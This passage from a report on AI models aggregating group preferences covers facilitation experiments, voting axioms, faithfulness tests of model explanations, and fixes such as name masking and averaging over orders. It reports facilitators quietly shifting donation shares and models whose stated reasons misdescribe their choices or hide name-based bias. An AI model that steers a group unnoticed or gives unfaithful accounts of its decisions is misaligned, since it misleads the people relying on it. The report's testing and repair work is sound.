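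A model can also influence a group's decision without making it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people in groups of three discuss how to divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. Each group completed three rounds with three charities per round. In each round, members divided a budget individually, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then divided it again.

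The first experiment, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared a facilitator that summarised the discussion, one that looked for problems such as premature agreement, and no facilitator. Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement in either experiment, perhaps because the median agreement score was already 91 out of 100 after discussion in the first round, which left little room for improvement.

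Facilitation changed where some of the money went. In the second experiment, the Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-seeking facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. The transcripts suggest that one reason is that facilitators often restated a split one member had proposed, which could make an unusual proposal look like the natural starting point.

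In an exploratory analysis, Parisi and colleagues looked for such shifts across nine charities and two kinds of facilitator, making 18 comparisons. Both shifts had p-values below 0.001, so they are unlikely to be due to chance even with that many comparisons. The evidence is weaker if the test treated members of the same group as independent, because most groups largely agreed by the end.

Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But the number of messages still varied about as much from person to person as before, so people's impressions would not have shown what the facilitator was doing.

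This steering does not in itself violate Pareto or monotonicity. Both axioms concern how a rule turns ballots into a result, and the facilitator influenced the ballots. Moving money from one charity to another also leaves people who favour the first worse off and people who favour the second better off, so neither division is better for everyone. The researchers compared groups with and without a facilitator, but to show a monotonicity violation they would have had to add support for a charity and find that it received less.

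However, the formula that combined the groups' allocations can violate monotonicity. To encourage agreement, Parisi and colleagues weighted each group's allocation by its agreement score. Suppose all three members of a group give half the budget to charity A and half to charity B, so their score is 100. If one member then gives everything to A, the group's average share for A rises from 50% to 67%, but its score falls to 67 under the study's formula. The group's weight times A's share falls from 50 to 44, so if there are many other groups and they give A little, the member's added support reduces the money A receives.

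### Ordinary rules that penalise support

Instant-runoff voting fails in a similar way. In the earlier example with seventeen diners, Thai loses to sushi once two diners move Thai from second place to first. A tester can give a model the profiles from before and after the change. A model that chose Thai before and sushi after would fit instant runoff but not plurality or the Borda count, because after the change Thai has the most first places and leads sushi by 21 Borda points to 14.

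An aggregator can also violate monotonicity by switching between rules that are each monotonic. Suppose Ana rates Thai 9 and pizza 6, while Ben rates Thai 4 and pizza 6. The aggregator uses the additive rule unless Ana's and Ben's ratings of the additive winner differ by more than 5, in which case it uses least misery. Thai wins by 13 to 12. If Ana raises Thai to 10, the difference becomes 6 and the aggregator switches to least misery. Pizza then wins because its lowest rating is 6 and Thai's is 4. Both choices are Pareto efficient, but Thai loses because Ana raised her rating of it. Du's models sometimes maximised the total and sometimes protected the less satisfied person, so their efficient choices don't show that they are monotonic.

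Berker and colleagues found the same problem in their method, which picks the voting rule whose results differ least between random halves of the voters. In one example, the method ranks options by how few voters put them last, and option b comes second. When some voters raise b, the method switches to plurality, and b drops to third.

The researchers prove that this can happen with any anonymous method for picking rules that picks the reversed rule when every ballot is turned upside down. For example, such a method would switch from the rule that counts last places to plurality. But a method that switches between rules keeps any property they all share if that property concerns one profile at a time, such as Pareto efficiency or always electing a Condorcet winner.

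Berker and colleagues also measured how often their method violates monotonicity when it picks from five scoring rules. All five rules are monotonic, so every violation came from switching between them. They used simulated profiles of 100 voters and 1,392 real elections. For each profile, they raised the winning option on between 20% and 80% of the ballots and checked whether it lost first place. With ten or more options, the violation rate was below 5% in every set except the one with uniformly random rankings.

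Violations would be hard to detect in a language model with a similarly low violation rate. If the model's repeat baseline is 10%, a tester comparing single runs needs about 3,800 profiles for an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 2 percentage points over that baseline.

When a test finds a violation, the tester should check whether a known rule gives the same winners before and after the change. One match could be a coincidence, but if instant runoff explains nearly all of a model's violations, people can predict when support will backfire, check the count, and decide whether they accept that rule. If no known rule explains the violations, the model's choice may depend on a change in wording or on who gave the extra support, and Ben cannot know whether saying he likes Thai will help or hurt its chances.

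## Comparing the model's stated reasons with what it did

Asking a model which rule it used is quicker than auditing it, but its answer may not describe how it decided. An audit takes hundreds of prompts, while friends choosing a restaurant in a group chat see one recommendation and perhaps a reason, such as "Thai has the highest combined score". If the reason is accurate, the friends can check it, object to the rule, and predict what the model will do next time. Otherwise, they have agreed to a rule the model didn't use.

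In *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* (2025), the purposes of explanations include mediating between group members and justifying trade-offs. But Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025) point out in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* that an explanation can mislead by being factually wrong or by being unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the system works. Suppose a model tells a group of friends that it chose Thai food because Thai had the highest score. The explanation is factually wrong if pizza had the highest score. It is unfaithful if Thai did have the highest score but the model chose it because Ana's ballot came first, and the friends can't discover this by adding up the scores.

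Even accurate explanations seem to help people less than designers hoped. *Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation* (Barile, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments, with 399 and 288 people, in which explaining the voting rule did not make recommendations seem fairer or more satisfying. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025), 271 people saw restaurant recommendations for invented groups, with no explanation, a written one, or a written one and a chart. The explanations did not improve scores on a test that included predicting the system's choices and spotting wrong recommendations. Ordinary software applied the rules in these studies, so the explanations were true. A group is even less likely to notice when a fluent but false explanation doesn't fit the result.

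### What four small models did and how they explained it

*Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* compared models' recommendations with their explanations for 1,500 invented groups. Each group had four members, with random ratings from 0 to 100 for 25, 50 or 75 options. The prompt gave the members and options neutral labels and named no voting rule. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral NeMo, Gemma 3 and Phi-4) each returned a top ten and an explanation of its procedure.

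The researchers compared each top ten with those of four rules, using a standard score for ranked lists called NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain):

NDCG@10 = (1/Z) × Σ rᵢ / log₂(i + 1), summed over positions i = 1 to 10.

Here rᵢ is the value the rule gives to the option in position i, and Z is the highest possible sum, so a perfect list scores 1. The logarithm makes early positions count more, with a weight of 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. In the simplest version, rᵢ is 1 if the option is in the rule's top ten and 0 if it isn't.

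The table gives the scores for 25 options, followed by the share of explanations that described averaging the ratings and the share that appealed to "popularity" without defining it:

| | Additive | Most pleasure | Least misery | Approval | Averaging | Undefined popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | **0.92** | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 21% | 76% |
| Mistral | **0.89** | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 67% | 25% |
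| Gemma | 0.91 | **0.95** | 0.77 | 0.88 | 74% | 24% |
| Phi | **0.91** | **0.91** | 0.79 | 0.86 | 97% | 2% |
| Random list | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | – | – |

Gemma's lists were closest to the most-pleasure rule, which uses only each option's highest rating, but 74% of its explanations described averaging. Llama's lists were closest to the additive rule, but most of its explanations were too vague to check, because an explanation such as "I recommended the most popular items" fits almost any list.

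Llama's explanations also changed with the number of options. With 75 options, 74% described averaging, only 23% cited popularity without defining it, and 75% mentioned similarity between members or options, up from 26%. Yet its lists were closest to the additive rule at every size. The share of Mistral's explanations that claimed to provide diversity rose from 11% to 64%, but the options had no descriptions and their ratings were random, so it is unclear what kind of diversity it could have provided. The lists and explanations differed little between groups with similar tastes and groups with different tastes.

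These results are good evidence that the explanations are unreliable as a group, but they don't prove any particular explanation false. Every member rated every option, so averaging and adding produce the same ranking. Phi's explanations are therefore compatible with its closeness to the additive rule. The rules also overlap, because an option with a high total usually has a high top rating too. Gemma may have tried to average and failed, since small models often make mistakes with 100 or more ratings even when the prompt names the rule. The study reports the scores and the explanations separately, so we don't know whether the lists Gemma attributed to averaging were the ones that departed from it.

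The measurements have weaknesses too. Software labelled the explanations by searching for keywords, and it could give one explanation several labels. Its labels agreed substantially with the ones researchers assigned by hand to 100 explanations (κ = 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But searching for keywords can't show whether averaging was the whole procedure or one step in it.

It is also unclear which version of NDCG@10 the study used. In the simplest version, random lists would score 0.40 on average with 25 options, 0.20 with 50 and 0.13 with 75. The study's random lists scored about 0.67, 0.52 and 0.41 against the additive rule, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The researchers may have compared each list only with the best ordering of the same ten options, in which case random lists would average about 0.70, 0.52 and 0.41. If so, a list containing only one of the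 rule's ten options would score a perfect 1 if that option came first, and the scores would be a poor measure of how many of the right options a model found. Finally, all four models are small and had modest abilities even when the study appeared in 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

### Running the stated rule

A more precise test checks each explanation against the choice it accompanies. The tester asks the model to choose an option and state its rule precisely enough for someone else to apply. Separate, ordinary software then applies that rule to the same profile, and the tester counts how often the model's choice is not among the rule's winners. The tester counts explanations that are too vague to run, such as "the best overall fit", separately, because leaving them out would reward vagueness.

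As in the test for Condorcet winners, the tester needs profiles on which the common rules pick different winners. Even then, some explanations will match the model's choices by chance. Suppose a model chooses the additive winner on 80% of profiles and the least-misery winner on the rest, and its explanations name the two rules in the same proportions but independently of its choices. The explanations will still match the choices 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The tester can estimate this chance rate by pairing each choice with the explanation from a different profile.

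An arithmetic error may also cause a mismatch, so the tester should separately tell the model to apply the rule it named. The three models Du tested made no errors in this check with ten ratings, so arithmetic is unlikely to explain a mismatch on profiles of that size. His delegating prompt asked for a brief explanation. All three explanations fit the choices in the profile shown earlier, but he did not report this comparison for the other profiles.

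Searches found no study that runs this test on group choices. The closest is *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), which had models play poker by a rule that compares the chance of winning with the price of staying in. The models wrote down both numbers and the rule before announcing a decision. In 33.4% of one model's errors and 8.4% of another's, the numbers were plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision didn't follow from them. In the first model, phrases such as "a weak hand" overrode the rule it had just stated, and it consistently leaned towards avoiding risk. A model can therefore state a rule correctly and not apply it. In a group decision, the equivalent would be a model that adds up the ratings correctly, states that the highest total wins, and then recommends something else because one member seemed unenthusiastic.

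A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a model can choose first and then find a rule that fits. In Du's profile, a model that chose C for any reason could truthfully add that C has the highest total. The tester can check by changing the ratings so that the stated rule gives a different winner. If the companion's rating of C falls from 9 to 6, C's total drops to 7 and D leads with 8. A model that maximises the total should then switch to D. *Position* (2026) describes the general form of this check, in which the tester changes the factor that the model cited as decisive and checks whether the answer changes accordingly.

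### Changing a name and reading the explanation

The same idea works for things that should not affect the result. The tester finds profiles where swapping two names or moving a ballot changes the winner, then checks whether the model's explanation mentions the name or the position.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of test for hiring, loans and university admissions. Their software generated details that might influence a decision, wrote versions of each application with and without the detail, and compared the decisions of seven models. It reported an effect if decisions changed significantly more often in one direction than the other and the model cited the detail as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed. The effects it found were between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, and those involving gender always favoured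 women.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants with a minority religion than for those with a majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. For one pair of applications that differed only in religion, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version but said other strengths outweighed them in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only one version.

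Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, sometimes only to dismiss them as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as a mention. For group choices, dismissals should be counted separately, because a claim like "I weighed everyone equally" is more misleading than silence if swapping two people's names changes the winner.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that the same input can produce different answers and different explanations, so a single run can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. In the earlier invented example, 36 winners changed when the names were exchanged, but 20 changed when the same input was repeated. If none of the 36 explanations mentions a name, many may still be accurate, because the names may not have caused those changes. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version once, so some of the changed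 decisions they found may also be due to chance, and the low rate of mentions may exaggerate how much the models left out. The tester can avoid this problem by running both versions many times and reading the explanations only for profiles where the names clearly affect how often each option wins.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a stated principle that failed such a test. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

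For groups, the hardest case to detect is a model that switches between defensible rules. Suppose that in Du's profile, the model chooses C when the companion is called Ana, explaining that C has the highest total, and D when the companion is called Ben, explaining that D has the highest minimum. Both explanations are factually correct, and software that applies each stated rule gets the same choice as the model. But the name determined which rule the model used, which can only be detected by comparing the two versions.

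### How much the stated reasons reveal

The GPT-5.2 example is atypical of Mayne and colleagues' results. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Five other models then predicted what each model would decide in a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation. Seeing the explanations reduced the number of prediction errors by 11% to 37%. They helped slightly more than explanations written by other models that had made the same decision, so a model seems to have some information about its own behaviour that other models lack.

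But for 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The explanations also removed only 6% of the errors on dilemmas about whom a car should kill, compared with 43% on predictions of diabetes. Settling a disagreement between friends may be closer to the dilemmas, since it involves a trade-off between people and has no correct diagnosis, but nobody has tested this.

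Freedman and Toni (2026) compared stated and actual reasons more directly in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. Models chose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety and two other attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight each model gave each attribute. The estimates predicted 80% of new choices, but models named the attribute with the most estimated influence only 61% of the time. The mismatch rate was 42% when the top two attributes were nearly equal, compared with 11% when one clearly dominated.

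They also tested 314 mismatches by hiding one attribute at a time. Hiding the attribute with the most influence, as estimated from the model's choices, changed what it chose in 59% of cases. Hiding the attribute the model had named did so in 36%, so the stated reason still mattered in many of these cases.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o to follow random preferences when choosing between purchases like flats and refrigerators, without ever showing it the weights given to attributes such as ceiling height. The model's reports of these weights were moderately accurate. They had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights behind its choices, which rose to 0.74 after training on accurate reports. A tester could replace the attributes with people. The model would choose between two restaurants for the same four friends many times, with different ratings,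 and the tester would estimate how much each friend's ratings influenced the choice. The tester could then compare those weights with the model's own account of whose preferences counted most. The earlier results may not carry over to this test, because GPT-4o is an old model and weights for people are a more sensitive subject than weights for ceiling height.

Written reasoning may be more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this, and also evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model that has to add up 100 ratings may depend on the totals it writes down, but it can choose between two restaurants for three friends without writing anything. Arcuschin and colleagues note that even reasoning the model needs may omit some of what influenced the answer. For example,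 the written totals can be correct but omit why the model added the ratings instead of protecting the least satisfied person.

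## Removing names and averaging over orders

When names or list order change a group's result, the easiest fix is to tell the model to ignore them. Masking the names, averaging the model's answers over many orders, and changing its architecture are stronger fixes, because their guarantees don't depend on how well the model follows instructions.

### Telling the model to ignore identity

*Can Fairness Be Prompted?* tested such instructions on three small open models that recommended jobs and news, with 300 users for each task. The prompt listed ten items from a user's history and asked for recommendations for "this user", or for someone described by a pronoun or a role, such as "her" or "a senior citizen". The researchers then added an instruction that called the model an unbiased recommender, told it to reflect on possible biases, or named the attribute that must not affect its recommendations.

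For each group, the researchers measured how similar the recommendations were to those for "this user". Their unfairness score is the standard deviation of this similarity across groups. In the best case, telling Llama 3.1 to reflect on biases cut its score for age in job recommendations by 74%, from 0.208 to 0.054. But all three instructions made Gemma 2's job recommendations less even between genders. They raised the gap in similarity between the most and least affected groups from 0.061 to between 0.167 and 0.180.

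A low score also doesn't prove that a model ignores age. For news, the age scores were close to zero even without an instruction, because mentioning any of the age-related roles changed almost the whole list. Llama's 74% improvement therefore means that the groups' recommendations differed from the neutral ones by more similar amounts. Those recommendations could still depend on age.

Some instructions made the models over-correct. When the instruction named gender and the prompt said "her", the models recommended much more news about women, such as women's sports, while the results for "him" and "them" hardly changed. In a group decision, a model might similarly respond to a warning about sexism by giving Ana's ballot extra weight.

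An instruction that works in a simple test may also fail in use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four anti-bias instructions on models that screened job applicants. The models showed little bias until the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. These biases concern candidates rather than voters, but they are a reason to test an instruction with the kind of prompt the group will use.

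### What masking guarantees

Suppose software replaces the names Ana, Carla, Ben and Dev with "Voter 1" to "Voter 4", numbered from the top line to the bottom. If the names trade places while the ballots stay on their lines, the model receives the same prompt, so the probability of each result can't change. This guarantee holds for every model and needs no test, but it covers only the information the software removes.

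Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested masking in a setting close to a group decision. Copies of a model answered a question, read another copy's answer, and answered again. The prompt labelled each earlier answer as the model's own or a peer's. When the two answers differed, the researchers measured how often the model adopted the peer's answer, minus how often it kept its own. In their theory, this gap is

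[(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight on peer − weight on self)] / total.

Removing the labels is meant to make the model give its own answer and the peer's equal weight. On medical questions with the labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time, a gap of 60.8 points. Without the labels, the gap was 2.4 points. The model also gave up a correct answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, while it corrected a wrong answer only 14.9% less often.

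Masking didn't close the gap everywhere. Across the 20 combinations of model and task, the gaps without labels ranged from −15.7 to 11.1 points, although identical copies should show no gap on average. Some of this may be chance, but a model might also recognise its own answer from the wording or its place in the prompt.

### What gets past the mask

Alphabetical numbering would still make Ana Voter 1 every time, so the software should shuffle the ballots before numbering them.

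Writing style and stated facts are harder to hide than names. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, added languages, hobbies, school activities and volunteering to 100 nameless resumes, making 4,000 versions that suggested four ethnicities and two genders in Singapore. The models identified ethnicity and gender almost perfectly, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) above 0.9 for both. Removing the languages lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score for ethnicity from 0.972 to 0.130. In hiring decisions, the 18 models overall favoured resumes with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, and asking for a short explanation before the decision widened the gaps for some models.

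Tan and colleagues deliberately used stereotypical details, so ordinary text may reveal less. *Beyond the Name* (2026) graded such cues by strength and kept the listed languages the same. Models still recovered the intended group 75.7% of the time overall. They always succeeded with the strongest cues, but their success rates ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% with the weakest.

For a group decision, software can reduce each message to a ranking, which removes the writing style along with any reasons the person gave. If the text has to stay, people who run their own model can edit its internal activity instead. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's internal activity over inputs associated with each of two groups, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction that tracks race or gender. They then moved the activity along this direction to the midpoint between the groups. This reduced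 the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points, including when the college on a resume was the only sign of race. The method needs a separate direction for each attribute, so it can't stop a model from recognising a particular person by their jokes.

### When masking deletes a need

Ben's peanut allergy identifies him to anyone who knows the group, and software that strips personal details may delete it as health information. The model would then satisfy anonymity by treating his ballot like any other, but it might choose the Thai restaurant that cooks with peanuts.

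The software should remove the name and keep the need on the right ballot, for example by writing "Voter 3 cannot eat at a restaurant that cooks with peanuts". It must also use the same label throughout. If Ana's message mentions Ben's allergy, "Ben" has to become "Voter 3" there too, or the allergy will no longer be linked to his ballot. The software can also change "I'm pregnant, so no raw fish" to "cannot eat raw fish", which hides the speaker's sex but keeps the dietary restriction.

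A mask can also hide that a decision affects one person far more than the others. Bachmann and colleagues question equal weights in that case. A model can't weight people differently if it can't tell them apart, so a group that wants unequal weights has to choose them openly.

### Averaging over every order

After masking, the ballots still have an order and the options still have labels. Permutation averaging runs the model on every order of the ballots and every assignment of labels to the options, then translates each label back into its option and pools the results. The prompt always lists Option A first, so reassigning the labels also moves each restaurant through every position in the list.

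Let g(x, P) be the probability that the model chooses option x from the masked profile P, with n voters and m options. The pooled probability is

G(x, P) = 1/(n! × m!) × Σ g(τ(x), τ(π(P))),

where the sum runs over every order π of the ballots and every renaming τ of the options.

To prove anonymity, suppose the voters first exchange ballots according to some reordering σ. The terms of the sum become g(τ(x), τ(π(σ(P)))). Applying σ and then each π produces every order of the ballots exactly once, so the sum contains the same terms. Therefore G(x, σ(P)) = G(x, P).

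The proof of neutrality is similar. If ρ renames the options on every ballot, the terms for ρ(x) are g(τ(ρ(x)), τ(ρ(π(P)))). As τ ranges over all renamings, applying ρ and then τ also produces every renaming exactly once, so G(ρ(x), ρ(P)) = G(x, P).

The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it doesn't show that the choice is good. Averaging over orders makes even a model that always answers "Option A" perfectly neutral, though the model still ignores every ballot.

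Four voters can be listed in 4! = 24 orders and five options in 5! = 120, so full averaging takes 24 × 120 = 2,880 runs. With ten voters it would take about 435 million. Averaging over a random sample of orders takes much less compute. If an option's pooled probability is p, the standard error of its share in 100 random orders is √(p(1 − p)/100), which is at most 5 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point could take 2,500 runs, almost as many as full averaging with four voters.

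If software first randomly shuffles the ballots and labels, even a single run is anonymous and neutral in terms of probability, because each option wins with exactly its pooled probability. With more runs, the result depends less on luck. If Thai's pooled probability is 55% and pizza's is 45%, a single run chooses pizza 45% of the time, but pizza leads after 100 runs only about 13% of the time.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, tried this kind of averaging on small neural networks that they had trained to act as voting rules. These were not language models. The networks handled up to 55 voters and five options. A profile counted as a success only if the result held up under 50 random rearrangements:

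| | Anonymity | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, no averaging | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Standard network, all option orders | 89.2% | 100% |
| Standard network, 120 sampled voter and option orders | 89.8% | 86.8% |
| Convolutional network, no averaging | 85.2% | 67.2% |
| Convolutional network, all option orders | 92.2% | 100% |
| Convolutional network, 120 sampled voter and option orders | 86.0% | 86.5% |

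Averaging over all option orders guaranteed neutrality, as expected from the proof, but averaging over a sample of orders left failures on more than a tenth of the profiles. These failures don't necessarily favour anyone, since a small sampling error can change the winners of a close contest.

### Why rotating the list is weaker

Rotating four ballots and five options takes only 4 × 5 = 20 runs and puts each ballot and each option in every position equally often. This cancels a fixed advantage for any one position. As in the earlier order test, it does not cancel a bias that depends on which ballot or option follows which.

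Suppose three of five friends want Thai and two want pizza. An imaginary model chooses whatever two neighbouring ballots agree on first, reading from the top, and follows the majority if no neighbours agree. Here are its choices over the five rotations of two starting orders:

| Starting order | Choices | Thai's share |
|---|---|---|
| Thai, Thai, Thai, pizza, pizza | Thai, Thai, pizza, pizza, Thai | 60% |
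| Thai, Thai, pizza, Thai, pizza | Thai, Thai, Thai, Thai, Thai | 100% |

The ballots are the same, so an anonymous method would give Thai the same share both times. Averaging over all 120 orders gives Thai 80% wherever the list starts. The proof fails for rotations because swapping two people and then rotating the list can produce an order that is not a rotation of the original.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, faced this problem when they trained models on multiple-choice questions with four options. A comes directly before B in three of the four rotations, so they added the reversed order, DCBA. Their training rewards a model for giving the same answer in all five orders. It reduced order bias without requiring extra runs when the model is used, but it doesn't guarantee the same answer in every order.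 Training on reshuffled examples alone may not be enough. Hornischer and Terzopoulou found that it didn't reliably improve anonymity or neutrality more than training on the same number of new examples did.

A group can still use rotations if it shuffles the list first. Every rotation of a randomly shuffled list is a random order, so each option wins with the right probability overall, and nobody gains an advantage by being first more often than the others.

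### What averaging cannot repair

In the earlier profile with a planted option, all three friends rank Thai above the noodle bar. Suppose a model chooses noodles whenever they are Option A and Thai otherwise. Noodles are Option A in a quarter of the label assignments, so the pooled probabilities are 75% for Thai and 25% for noodles. Averaging makes the error equally likely whatever the order but doesn't remove it, so a group that draws its winner from these probabilities violates Pareto efficiency a quarter of the time.

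Choosing the option with the highest pooled share solves the problem here, but not if the model chooses noodles in most orders. If order bias is strong, averaging can also hide a preference, as *Fragile Preferences* found at temperature 0, so the repeated runs should use a higher temperature.

Averaging also leaves real ties unbroken. In the earlier deadlock between Ana and Ben, full averaging gives Thai and pizza exactly 50% each, so they need a lottery or a tie-break they agreed on beforehand. With a sample of 100 random orders, the shares are exactly equal only 8% of the time, so one option will usually appear to lead. Chance decides fairly which one it is, but Ana and Ben may mistake the result for a judgment about their preferences.

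### A model that cannot use the order

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes a model's architecture so that a single run gives an answer that doesn't depend on the order of the items. The user marks part of the prompt as a set, such as a list of answers or, in principle, ballots. Two changes to the architecture then remove the order of the set's members but keep the order of words within each member.

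One change is to the position encoding. An ordinary model numbers the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a prompt from beginning to end. Set-LLM starts every member of a set at the same number. If one ballot's first choice is at position 20, every other ballot's first choice is too, and all the second choices share a later position.

The other change concerns the attention mask, which controls which tokens the model can use when it processes another token. Set-LLM drops the usual restriction to earlier tokens in the prompt, because that restriction alone can reveal the order. Its new mask is

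Mᵢⱼ = 0 if tokens i and j belong to different members of the same set, and 1 otherwise.

A zero blocks the connection, so the model processes each ballot separately and combines them only through the surrounding text and its answer.

The position encoding would not be enough without the new mask, which preserves the link between the first and second choices on the same ballot. In both the friends' cycle (Thai, pizza, sushi; pizza, sushi, Thai; sushi, Thai, pizza) and the profile with all three rankings reversed, each food appears once in first, second and third place. If each name is one token, a model without the mask can't distinguish the two profiles, although a majority prefers Thai to pizza in the first and pizza to Thai in the second. It could still apply what *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) calls a rank-based rule, such as the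 Borda count, but it couldn't work out head-to-head majorities.

Egressy and Stühmer prove that reordering a set can't change the model's output. The reordered tokens keep their position numbers and their connections, so every calculation has the same inputs. In practice, adding numbers in a different order can slightly change how a computer rounds them, so Egressy and Stühmer used 32-bit precision to keep these differences from building up.

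Tests of Set-LLM used four sets of multiple-choice questions and five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On one set of science questions, an ordinary Gemma 2B answered 56.3% correctly on average, but only 26.9% correctly in every order of the answer options. Taking the most frequent answer over all 24 orders gave about 60%, and Set-LLM reached 65.0% in a single run. Set-LLM beat the vote over orders in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

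Egressy and Stühmer call it the first permutation-invariant language model of its type, although *Prism-1* (2026) cites Set-Based Prompting, an order-independent method from 2024. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses shared positions in three small models that process images and text, again for multiple-choice questions.

None of these studies tests a language model on preference profiles, but simpler networks provide some evidence. *Learning to Elect* (2021) found that networks designed to ignore the order of their inputs are well suited to learning voting rules. Hornischer and Terzopoulou built one that averages numerical representations of the ballots, which makes it anonymous by design. When they also averaged over all orders of the options, it satisfied neutrality and Pareto efficiency on every test profile and chose the Condorcet winner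 in 96.8% of the random profiles that had one. These networks process only rankings, so they can't take account of a request or an allergy.

If Set-LLM were applied to ballots, it would guarantee anonymity only if names were masked, because a name on a ballot is part of that ballot's text. It would not guarantee neutrality, because the ballots have to refer to the options somehow and the model may be biased toward the label "Option A" wherever it appears. Averaging over the labels would fix this, and with five options it would take 120 runs instead of 2,880.

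### Choosing a repair

For a dinner among friends, software can mask the names, shuffle the ballots and labels, and run the model once. This costs almost nothing and gives everyone the same chance before the shuffle. The friends should agree beforehand to accept the first answer. An instruction to ignore identity is worth adding only if tests show that it helps with that model and kind of request.

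When people may dispute the outcome, as with a residents' budget, the organisers can pool 100 or more shuffled runs and publish the share of runs each option won. With two options and 100 runs, a lead of less than about 20 percentage points could be due to chance, so the organisers need more runs if the result is close. They should decide in advance when to stop and how to break a tie. If they can read the model's probabilities directly, they can calculate the exact average over all 2,880 orders for a small group, which others can check.

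An architecture like Set-LLM's makes sense for an organisation that trains its own model and makes many such decisions, because the cost of training is spread over all of them. The organisation should first test the model on ballots with a planted option, since a model unaffected by order can still choose an option nobody wants.

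## Letting the model gather ballots and a fixed rule decide

Masking and averaging can make a model treat people equally, but the model may still choose the noodle bar that everyone likes less than the Thai restaurant. A hybrid design avoids this by having the model talk to people and record their ballots, while ordinary software counts the ballots by a rule the group chose beforehand.

The model talks to each person separately about the options and drafts a ballot from what they say. The ballot counts only once that person has seen and confirmed it. Software then applies the rule, and the model explains the result. If the software also inserts the rule's name and the totals into the explanation, the group gets the true reason for the result, and anyone with the ballots can recount them.

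In *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) surveyed 52 early systems built from several language models and found that most either let one agent decide or took a plurality vote. Their own module, GEDI, added rules such as the Borda count and instant runoff.

### From the conversation to the ballot

Suppose the group uses the Borda count and breaks ties by lottery. On the confirmed ballots, the count satisfies all five of the axioms from the start. But the friends care about the whole process, which begins with what they tell the model. If mᵢ is what person i tells the model and r is the recording step, the result is

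f(r(m₁), …, r(mₙ)).

The axioms carry over from f to the whole process if the recording step meets matching conditions:

| Axiom | Condition on the recording step |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | The same message produces the same ballot, whoever sends it |
| Neutrality | If two restaurants trade places in a message, they trade places on the ballot |
| Pareto efficiency | A preference that everyone shares appears on every ballot |
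| Monotonicity | Warmer words about an option never move it down or reorder the others |
| Consistency across groups | A person's ballot doesn't depend on who else is in the group |

Separate conversations help with the last condition, because the model can't read Carla's message in the light of Ben's.

A single misread message can change the winner. In the profile with four friends, Ana prefers Thai to pizza, but she writes, "Pizza's always good, but Thai if everyone's up for it." The model takes Thai to be her concession to the others and puts pizza first:

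| | What they want | What the model records |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Thai, pizza, sushi | pizza, Thai, sushi |
| Carla | Thai, sushi, pizza | Thai, sushi, pizza |
| Ben | pizza, Thai, sushi | pizza, Thai, sushi |
| Dev | pizza, Thai, sushi | pizza, Thai, sushi |
| Borda points | Thai 6, pizza 5, sushi 1 | pizza 6, Thai 5, sushi 1 |

The software counts correctly and violates no axiom on the recorded ballots, but the friends go to the wrong restaurant. Ana would probably have noticed the mistake if the model had shown her the ballot.

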